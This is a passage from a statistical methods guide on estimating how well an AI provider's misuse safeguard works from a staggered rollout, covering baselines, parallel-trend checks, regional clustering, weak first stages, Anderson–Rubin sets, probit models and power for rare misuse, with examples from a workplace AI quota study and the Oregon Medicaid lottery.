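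Even a public post's effect may not cancel exactly. If the post lowers misuse by 5% everywhere, the early wave's rate falls by 2.2 from 44 and the later wave's by 1.9 from 38. The 0.3 difference between these falls changes the ratio by 0.5.

When the email is sent a week in advance, the choice of baseline determines what the ratio measures. With the figures from the previous table and an email effect that stays at −3, a baseline week before the email gives a Wald-DID of −13, which includes the email's effect. A baseline between the email and the safeguard's activation gives −8, the safeguard's own effect, because the email lowers misuse by 3 in both weeks of the comparison. But if the email's effect has faded to −0.5 by the later week, the fading alone raises misuse by 2.5, and this second baseline gives only −3.8.

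Chen and colleagues suggest dating a treatment from its announcement if people are likely to change their behaviour then. For a provider, this gives the combined effect of the announcement and the safeguard. That is a sensible target if the two will always occur together, and the analyst can still subtract a range for γ afterwards.

### Checking a real staggered rollout

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a staggered change for which complete query logs exist. The paper is about workplace AI use, not misuse, and it uses ordinary difference-in-differences without a Wald ratio, but an analyst of a safeguard could copy most of its checks.

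A large medical-device company in China required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many filled the quota with repeated or irrelevant questions. In July 2025 headquarters cut the target to 100 in a memo that some branches treated only as guidance. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 adopted the new target in July, eight more did so by December and 15 kept the old one.

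The lower target reduced queries by 28.7 per employee a month, or 30%. Repeated or off-task queries fell by 26.0, and useful ones by a statistically insignificant 2.7. An estimator that does not use already-switched branches as comparisons gave a similar total reduction of 31.4, so negative weights were probably not a serious problem.

Gong and colleagues also confirmed from the logs that branches switched on the recorded dates. Employees' monthly totals clustered near 200 until their branch switched, then moved towards 100. A provider should measure coverage from its logs, not from the rollout plan.

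#### Trends before the rollout

The first check is whether misuse and coverage in each wave moved in parallel with those in other waves before the rollout reached it. In the company's data, query use and sales in switching branches followed similar paths to those in other branches until the switch.

This check can pass even when the assumption fails. Miyaji notes that it tests the weeks before the rollout, while the assumption concerns the weeks after, and that it may have little power. In the running example, the difference between two waves' weekly changes has a standard error of about 1.2 per 10,000. A test on one pair of weeks would miss a true gap of 2 per 10,000 almost two times in three, though such a gap would shift the Wald-DID by 3.3. Testing several earlier weeks helps. The analyst should also report the largest gap the data cannot rule out.

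#### What predicts a wave's date

Next, the analyst should find out how the provider chose the order of the waves, and test whether earlier misuse, account age or region predicts their dates. Gong and colleagues tested five branch characteristics, including size and earlier AI use, and found that together they did not significantly predict when a branch switched (p = 0.67).

With only 42 branches, however, the test could miss important differences. Before the change, branches that later switched averaged 88 queries per employee a month, and those that never switched averaged 67. Allowing each branch its own linear trend increased the estimated fall in useful queries from 2.7 to 8.7, and the larger estimate was marginally significant. The estimated fall in repeated and off-task queries hardly changed, so that finding is more secure than the claim that useful queries were unaffected.

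Interviewing the people who set the schedule may be more informative than any of these tests. If they say they moved some accounts to an earlier wave because misuse had spiked, the analyst should not assume parallel trends for those accounts, even if the earlier trends look parallel.

#### Anticipation

The last check is whether accounts reacted before the rollout reached them. Many employees in branches that switched late or never switched kept sending about 200 queries a month after other branches had switched. This suggests they didn't expect the lower target or copy colleagues in other branches.

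If the provider sets the dates at random, it can measure anticipation directly. *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (Chen and Li, 2026) compares groups with different start dates before either has started. A provider could compare accounts due to get the safeguard next week with accounts due to get it in two months. Any difference beyond chance is a reaction to the approaching date, such as people hurrying to make prohibited requests. Comparing the same groups after both have started shows how the effect depends on the length of exposure. If there is anticipation, the analyst can move the baseline back to a week before the anticipation began.

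#### Exclusion in the branch study

None of these checks tests exclusion. Gong and colleagues could follow sales employees in only eight branches, where the lower target raised these employees' monthly sales by about 7%. They call this a reduced-form effect. Sales may have risen because employees saved time on pointless queries, used the assistant for better purposes or had less catching up to do at the end of the month, and the data cannot separate these effects.

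A Wald ratio would hide this uncertainty. Off-task queries fell by 27.9 a month among the sales employees, so an analyst who used the lower target as an instrument for off-task queries would conclude that each query avoided raises sales by 0.07/27.9, or 0.25%. In the study's ordinary regression, one fewer off-task query is associated with 0.025% higher sales, a tenth as much. The regression may be biased too, but one would expect a gap this large if the lower target also raised sales in ways other than reducing off-task queries.

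## Rare misuse, few waves and weak take-up

In the running example, the estimate of the rollout's effect is precise largely because the provider assigned each of two million accounts separately. If it had assigned whole regions instead, an estimate from the same accounts would be much less precise. An estimate can also be too imprecise to use if the rollout barely changed coverage, or if misuse is so rare that even two million accounts include few cases.

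### Assigning the rollout by region

Suppose the provider divides its accounts into 40 regions of 50,000 and switches the safeguard on in 20 regions chosen at random. Accounts in the same region tend to resemble one another, for example because a fraud ring operates there. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* defines it as the variance of the cluster means divided by the variance of the individual observations. Assigning whole regions multiplies the variance of ρ by:

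1 + (accounts per region − 1) × ICC

Even an ICC of 0.0002 makes the factor 1 + 49,999 × 0.0002 = 11 here. The standard error of ρ rises from 0.86 to 2.85 per 10,000, as if the provider had about 180,000 accounts. The 95% interval for ρ widens from [−7.7, −4.3] to [−11.6, −0.4]. A direct effect of −0.4 would now be enough to make the result insignificant, compared with −4.3 before. An analyst who ignored the regions would report "95%" intervals that contain the true effect only about 45% of the time.

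The ICC is tiny because almost all the variation in a rare outcome is between individual accounts. Even so, regional misuse rates in this example have a standard deviation of 8.6 around an average of 37 per 10,000. Adding accounts to the same regions does little to average out these differences, so ten times as many accounts per region would lower the standard error only from 2.85 to 2.73. Splitting the original accounts into 80 regions would lower it to 2.10 if the ICC stayed the same.

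A provider should estimate the ICC from its own earlier weeks, because values from other settings vary widely. For women in Brazilian hospitals, *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* gives an ICC of 0.248 for postpartum haemorrhage, which affected 12.5% of the women, and 0.005 for uterine rupture, which affected 0.3%. Rarer complications in its table mostly had smaller ICCs, but even an ICC of 0.005 would multiply the variance in the regional rollout by about 250.

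The analyst must also check which scale an ICC uses. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found much larger ICCs from a logistic model than on the proportion scale. In the example, the regional differences correspond to an ICC of about 0.016 on the logistic scale. Using that value in the formula would multiply the variance by 800 instead of 11.

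Regional differences don't always require this correction. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends clustering at the level at which the treatment is independently assigned. If the provider assigns accounts individually, each half contains accounts from every region and the original standard error is appropriate.

### Few regions and few waves

Cluster-robust standard errors allow accounts within a region to be related in any way, but they assume that regions are independent, as *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) explains. Misuse that moves from one region to another would violate this assumption. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) notes that most of the usual methods also perform poorly with few clusters. With forty regions, only a modest correction is needed. Using the critical value for 38 degrees of freedom, 2.02,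 instead of 1.96 gives an interval for ρ of −11.8 to −0.2.

With fewer regions, the analyst can compare the observed difference with the differences under every other set of regions the provider could have chosen. If the rollout has no effect, the actual choice should not produce an unusually large difference. If the rollout reaches three of six regions, there are only 20 possible choices, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%. No result could then be significant at the 5% level, however many accounts each region has. If it reaches four of eight, there are 70 choices and the smallest p-value is 2.9%.

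A rollout in two large waves is an extreme case of having few waves. The earlier interval for the two-wave Wald-DID, −14 to −6, allows for chance differences between accounts but not for an event that affects one whole wave, such as a fraud campaign. The comparison has only one wave on each side, so the analyst can't use it to estimate how often such events occur and has to rely on data from earlier weeks.

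Data from before the rollout can also recover some of the lost precision. If regions' earlier misuse rates explain 80% of the variation between regions, adjusting for them lowers the standard error from 2.85 to about 1.49, and the interval for ρ becomes −8.9 to −3.1. When regions differ in size, Chen and Li recommend analysing scaled totals with such adjustments. A region's scaled total is its number of misusing accounts multiplied by the number of regions and divided by the total number of accounts across all regions. Their standard errors tend to be too large, and are valid only if there are many regions and none dominates the total.

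### When the rollout barely changes coverage

Suppose the provider only invites customers in the 20 reached regions to switch the safeguard on. Coverage there is 13%, compared with 10% elsewhere, so the first stage π is 0.03. If the invitation also has a direct effect on misuse of −1 per 10,000, it biases the Wald ratio by −1/0.03, or −33 per 10,000. With the original first stage of 0.60, the bias would be −1.7 per 10,000.

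The invitation also creates a precision problem. If regional coverage rates have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, the standard error of π is 0.02, and its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07. Because that interval includes zero, the analyst may be dividing by an estimate of π when the true π is zero, and the normal approximation behind the ordinary interval can fail.

#### The Anderson–Rubin set

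The Anderson–Rubin set avoids the division. It contains all values of the safeguard's effect that the data do not reject, and it is valid even when the first stage is weak. For a candidate effect b and an assumed direct effect γ, the test statistic is:

t(b, γ) = (ρ − γ − bπ) / √[se(ρ)² − 2b × cov(ρ, π) + b² × se(π)²]

If both b and γ are correct, the numerator differs from zero only by chance. The calculation has four steps:

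1. Choose a range for γ and a candidate effect b.
2. Calculate ρ − bπ, the direct effect that would reconcile b with the estimates.
3. Keep b if this number is inside the range. Otherwise, set γ to the nearer end of the range and keep b if t is between −1.96 and 1.96.
4. Repeat for other values of b. The set is all the values kept.

In the original account-level rollout, with γ allowed to range from −3 to +1, the test rejects an effect of b = −2. That effect would require a direct effect of −6 + 2 × 0.60 = −4.8, which leaves a gap of −1.8 from the nearest allowed value, −3. Dividing the gap by the standard error of 0.86 gives −2.1. An effect of b = −3 leaves a gap of −1.2, and the test does not reject it. Because the first stage is so strong, the resulting set is practically the same as the union interval, −14.5 to −2.2.

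#### Why the set can be unbounded

For the invitation, suppose ρ is −0.3, which would match a safeguard effect of −10. With γ at zero and no correlation between the errors in ρ and π, the statistic is:

t(b) = (−0.3 − 0.03b) / √(2.85² + 0.02²b²)

As b grows, the terms that contain it dominate, and the size of t approaches 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. In this example, the size of t never gets much above 1.5, so the test rejects no value of b and the set is the whole number line. Lee shows that only the strength of the first stage determines whether the set is bounded, so narrowing the range for γ can't make it bounded.

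An unbounded confidence set is the right answer here because the data are compatible with a rollout that didn't change coverage at all. If it didn't, misuse in the two groups of regions would contain no information about the safeguard's effect. The true effect must be finite, since a misuse rate lies between 0 and 10,000 per 10,000, but the estimates don't rule out any effect within those limits. The ordinary interval runs from about −197 to +177. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) notes that ordinary confidence sets are always bounded, even when the instrument is too weak to justify a limit.

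The set can also split in two. If ρ were −6 with the same first stage, the set would contain every effect below about −13 and every effect above about +580. It would exclude zero because ρ would be significant. It would include large positive values because π might be slightly negative, and a negative ρ divided by a negative π is positive. An analyst certain that an invitation can't lower coverage could discard those positive values.

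#### When the ordinary interval is good enough

Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, argue that ordinary intervals are usually reliable when there is only one instrument. The standard error grows as the first stage weakens, which largely offsets the effect of the bias on coverage. However weak the instrument is, a 95% interval covers the true effect at least 90% of the time unless the correlation between the errors in π and in ρ − βπ exceeds 0.76 in absolute value. They estimated this correlation to be at most 0.47 in three well-known studies.

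If the rollout is randomised by account, the correlation between chance differences in coverage and in misuse would usually be tiny. It is about 0.03 in the running example, because an account's coverage explains so little of whether it misuses the system. The correlation could be much higher in a regional rollout. If safety staff cover more accounts in regions with more misuse, whichever of the two groups of regions has more misuse by chance will tend to have more coverage too.

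Angrist and Kolesár also point out that robustness makes the interval longer. When the F-statistic, here (π/se(π))², is 16, the Anderson–Rubin interval is 15% to 32% longer than the ordinary one. When F is below about 4, it is infinitely long. They advise against the common practice of reporting results only if F exceeds a threshold such as 10, because this screening increases bias and makes the intervals misleading. Reporting results only if the estimated first stage has the expected sign roughly halves the bias and leaves the coverage of the intervals unchanged.

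### Picchetti's test and the Oregon lottery

Picchetti adapts the Anderson–Rubin test to rollouts in which accounts had different, unknown chances of being in the early wave. For each account, the analyst subtracts b times the change in coverage from the change in misuse. The test compares the average of this quantity in the two waves. Its standard error comes from the variation within each wave and tends to be too large.

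In one of Picchetti's simulations, with 200 units and 4% compliers, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true effect only 78% of the time. The Anderson–Rubin set covered it 95% of the time but was unbounded in 94% of the simulated rollouts.

The test can also allow for contamination, the part of the estimates that comes from switchers, always-takers and different trends. If M is the limit on contamination in ρ and F the limit on contamination in π, the analyst keeps b when:

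|ρ − bπ| ≤ M + |b| × F + 1.96 × standard error

The earlier example set M to 3, including possible direct effects, and gave a range of −15 to −5 before sampling error. If the first stage could also be wrong by up to 0.05, the range widens to −16.4 to −4.6. For the invitation, which has a first stage of 0.03, allowing the same error would remove any limit on the effect.

Picchetti derives a worst-case value for M from how unequal the accounts' chances were, but it is of little use when misuse is rare. If those chances had a standard deviation of 0.1 and misuse in one week was unrelated to misuse in the other, the worst-case value would be about 360 per 10,000, or 60 times ρ. Differences in past trends between the waves are a more useful guide to M.

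#### The results for Oregon

The Oregon Medicaid lottery has a strong first stage and known odds, so analysts can use it to check how these methods perform. The data cover 24,615 people in 22,159 households. Because the state selected whole households, Picchetti clusters by household. This reduces precision only slightly, since households in the data average just 1.1 people.

Of the people who were not selected, 15% still enrolled in Medicaid. The table shows the estimated effects of Medicaid on emergency-department use, based on changes over time, with 95% Anderson–Rubin sets in brackets.

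| Outcome | Ignoring household size | Comparing within household sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.44) |
| Any visit, percentage points | 6.0 (0.3 to 11.6) | 6.8 (1.1 to 12.5) |

The first-stage estimate is about 40 times its standard error, so the confidence sets for visits per year are almost identical to ordinary confidence intervals. People who were not selected averaged 0.64 visits per year, so an increase of 0.29 is large.

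Ignoring household size would have introduced contamination of about −0.007 visits per year into the reduced form. Making the result insignificant would have taken 0.028, four times as much. The result for having any visit at all is much more fragile, because contamination of less than 0.1 percentage points would make it insignificant. The estimated contamination is −0.2 points. This pushes the estimate towards zero, but an analyst who didn't know the direction could not have ruled out an effect of zero.

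### Yes-or-no outcomes and the probit model

The Wald ratio doesn't require a linear model of misuse when the provider assigns accounts at random. If the usual assumptions hold, it gives the effect on compliers no matter how rare misuse is. The normal approximation does require enough misusing accounts, and the running example has plenty, with 3,400 in one half and 4,000 in the other.

A linear model can be less suitable when the analyst wants the average effect on all accounts, or when the instrument takes many values. In Taylor and Wulff's simulations with a continuous treatment, the linear estimate was within about 1% of the true average effect when the instrument was normally distributed, but 20% too small when it was highly skewed. An instrument that counts days since activation could be skewed this way if a few accounts got the safeguard long before the rest. Taylor and Wulff did not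 simulate a linear analysis with an instrument with only two values.

They extend the union and local-to-zero intervals to a probit model, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, an account misuses the system if an index is above zero:

α + βD + γZ + ε > 0

Here β and γ are in units of the index, not misuse per 10,000, and ε has a normal distribution. The analyst first predicts coverage from the rollout and keeps the residual, the part of coverage that the rollout does not explain. Next, the analyst fits the probit model to misuse, with γ fixed at an assumed value and the residual included as an extra variable to adjust for confounding. The analyst then calculates the average change in the probability of misuse, repeats the calculation for other values of γ, and combines the results as in the linear case.

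Coverage is also a yes-or-no variable, which makes the model depend more heavily on its assumptions. A bivariate probit models coverage and misuse jointly and assumes that their unobserved causes follow a joint normal distribution. In simulations where this assumption held and the unobserved causes had a correlation of 0.8, the bivariate probit estimated the effect almost exactly, while a two-step version underestimated it by about half. In another simulation, designed to fit the two-step version, the bivariate probit's estimate was 13% too high.

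Both versions estimate an average effect for everyone by extrapolating along an assumed curve. Nobody observes how much always-takers would misuse the system without the safeguard, so the estimate for them depends largely on the shape of that curve. A provider that has a random split and wants to know the effect on compliers has little reason to prefer a probit model to the Wald ratio.

#### Stating the direct effect on the right scale

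An analyst who uses a probit model can easily enter γ on the wrong scale. On one scale, ε has a variance of 1. But including the residual explains part of ε, and the software then rescales the index so that the remaining variance is 1. If r is the correlation between the unobserved causes of coverage and misuse, the same direct effect is larger on the software's scale by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). Entering γ without multiplying it by this factor makes its prior too narrow.

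For a normal prior that is wide compared with the sampling error, Taylor and Wulff calculate that the coverage of a 95% local-to-zero interval falls to 93.8% when r is 0.3, 88.3% when r is 0.6 and 76.0% when r is 0.8. Their simulation results were close to these figures. Converting the prior with the true value of r restored coverage to about 95%, and using an estimate of r gave 93% to 94%. This error can't occur in the linear model because it has only one scale.

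Taylor and Wulff recommend stating the direct effect as a change in probability and then converting it to the index scale. The conversion matters a great deal when misuse is rare. At a misuse rate of 40 per 10,000, a direct effect of −3 per 10,000 is about −0.026 on the index. Someone who entered −0.1 because it looked small would be assuming a direct effect of about −10 per 10,000, which is larger than the whole reduced-form effect.

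#### Three studies with both models

Taylor and Wulff applied both models to the studies of Catholic schools, family size and Confucian clans. The table gives their probit results in percentage points, with the linear results in brackets. The first two rows use the bivariate probit. The last two columns omit the signs of the direct effects.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Significance lost at | Sign lost at |
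|---|---|---|---|
| Graduating from high school | +7.3 (+15.3) | 1.9 (1.4) | 2.9 (2.7) |
| Mother working for pay | −21.1 (−11.7) | 1.6 (0.4) | 1.9 (0.7) |
| Borrowing from a bank | −3.9 (−3.9) | 0.7 (0.7) | 4.4 (4.4) |

The choice of model hardly affects the conclusion about Catholic schools. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld's estimated direct effect of 3.6 points is larger than all four breakdown values in that row, so if it applied to this sample, it would overturn the result in either model.

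For mothers' employment, the probit result is unstable, although it looks much more robust than the linear one. Adding twin births as a second instrument changed the probit estimate from −21.1 to −12.6 and the linear estimate only from −11.7 to −9.0. Taylor and Wulff warn against reading −21.1 as the average effect. An analyst who chose the probit model because it withstands a larger direct effect would be relying more on the model's assumptions than on the data.

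### How small an effect can a rollout detect?

A rough power calculation, made before the rollout, can show whether the study is worth running. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true ρ must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the smallest detectable effect among compliers is:

2.8 × se(ρ) / π

The table assumes a million accounts in each group, no direct effect and a first stage of 0.60. The regional rows use 40 regions whose misuse rates vary by the same percentage as in the earlier example. All figures are per 10,000 accounts.

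| Misuse rate without the rollout | Assigned by | se(ρ) | Smallest detectable ρ | Smallest detectable effect on compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Account | 0.89 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 40 | Region | 3.07 | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| 1 | Account | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Region | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

At a misuse rate of 40, the smallest reduction the account-level rollout can detect among compliers is 4.2, about 13% of their rate of 32. At a misuse rate of 1, the smallest detectable reduction is 0.66. If compliers also have a rate of 1, the safeguard would have to prevent two thirds of their misuse for the rollout to detect an effect. Regional assignment matters much less at this low rate because the small number of cases, about 100 in the unreached half, already limits precision.

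Allowing for a direct effect raises these thresholds. If the analyst must allow for a γ as low as −3 at a misuse rate of 40, the smallest detectable effect rises from 4.2 to 9.2, even if the true direct effect is zero. With a first stage of 0.03 and no direct effect, the smallest detectable effect would be 83, more than twice the overall misuse rate.

False alarms can make changes in rare misuse undetectable. The detector in the earlier example wrongly marked 10 of every 10,000 accounts. If the true misuse rate were 1 in 10,000, nearly all the accounts it marked would be errors, and the rollout would not show a detectable effect even if misuse disappeared completely in the half the safeguard reached. Reviewers need to confirm every case when misuse is rare.

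#### The rarest and gravest misuse

Suppose a safeguard stops all misuse by compliers, who would otherwise have the same misuse rate as everyone else. With a first stage of 0.60, the provider needs about 44 misusing accounts in the unreached half to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That takes about 440,000 accounts in each half if the misuse rate is 1 per 10,000 accounts, and about 440 million if it is 1 per 10 million.

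To show that a safeguard works against serious attempts to build a biological weapon, a study would have to let dozens of people get dangerous help. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of accounts, and it is another reason to keep such safeguards on for everyone and to judge them by red-teaming and a safety case.

Results from rolling out a safeguard against more common misuse, such as fraud, may not apply to rare misuse, because someone planning a mass-casualty attack may not give up as easily as a casual scammer.

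Finding no cases is also weak evidence that the safeguard works. If a provider finds no cases among a million protected accounts in a week, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the weekly rate is below about 3 per million. If the weekly rate without the safeguard were 1 per 10 million, the provider would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases among a million unprotected accounts either.
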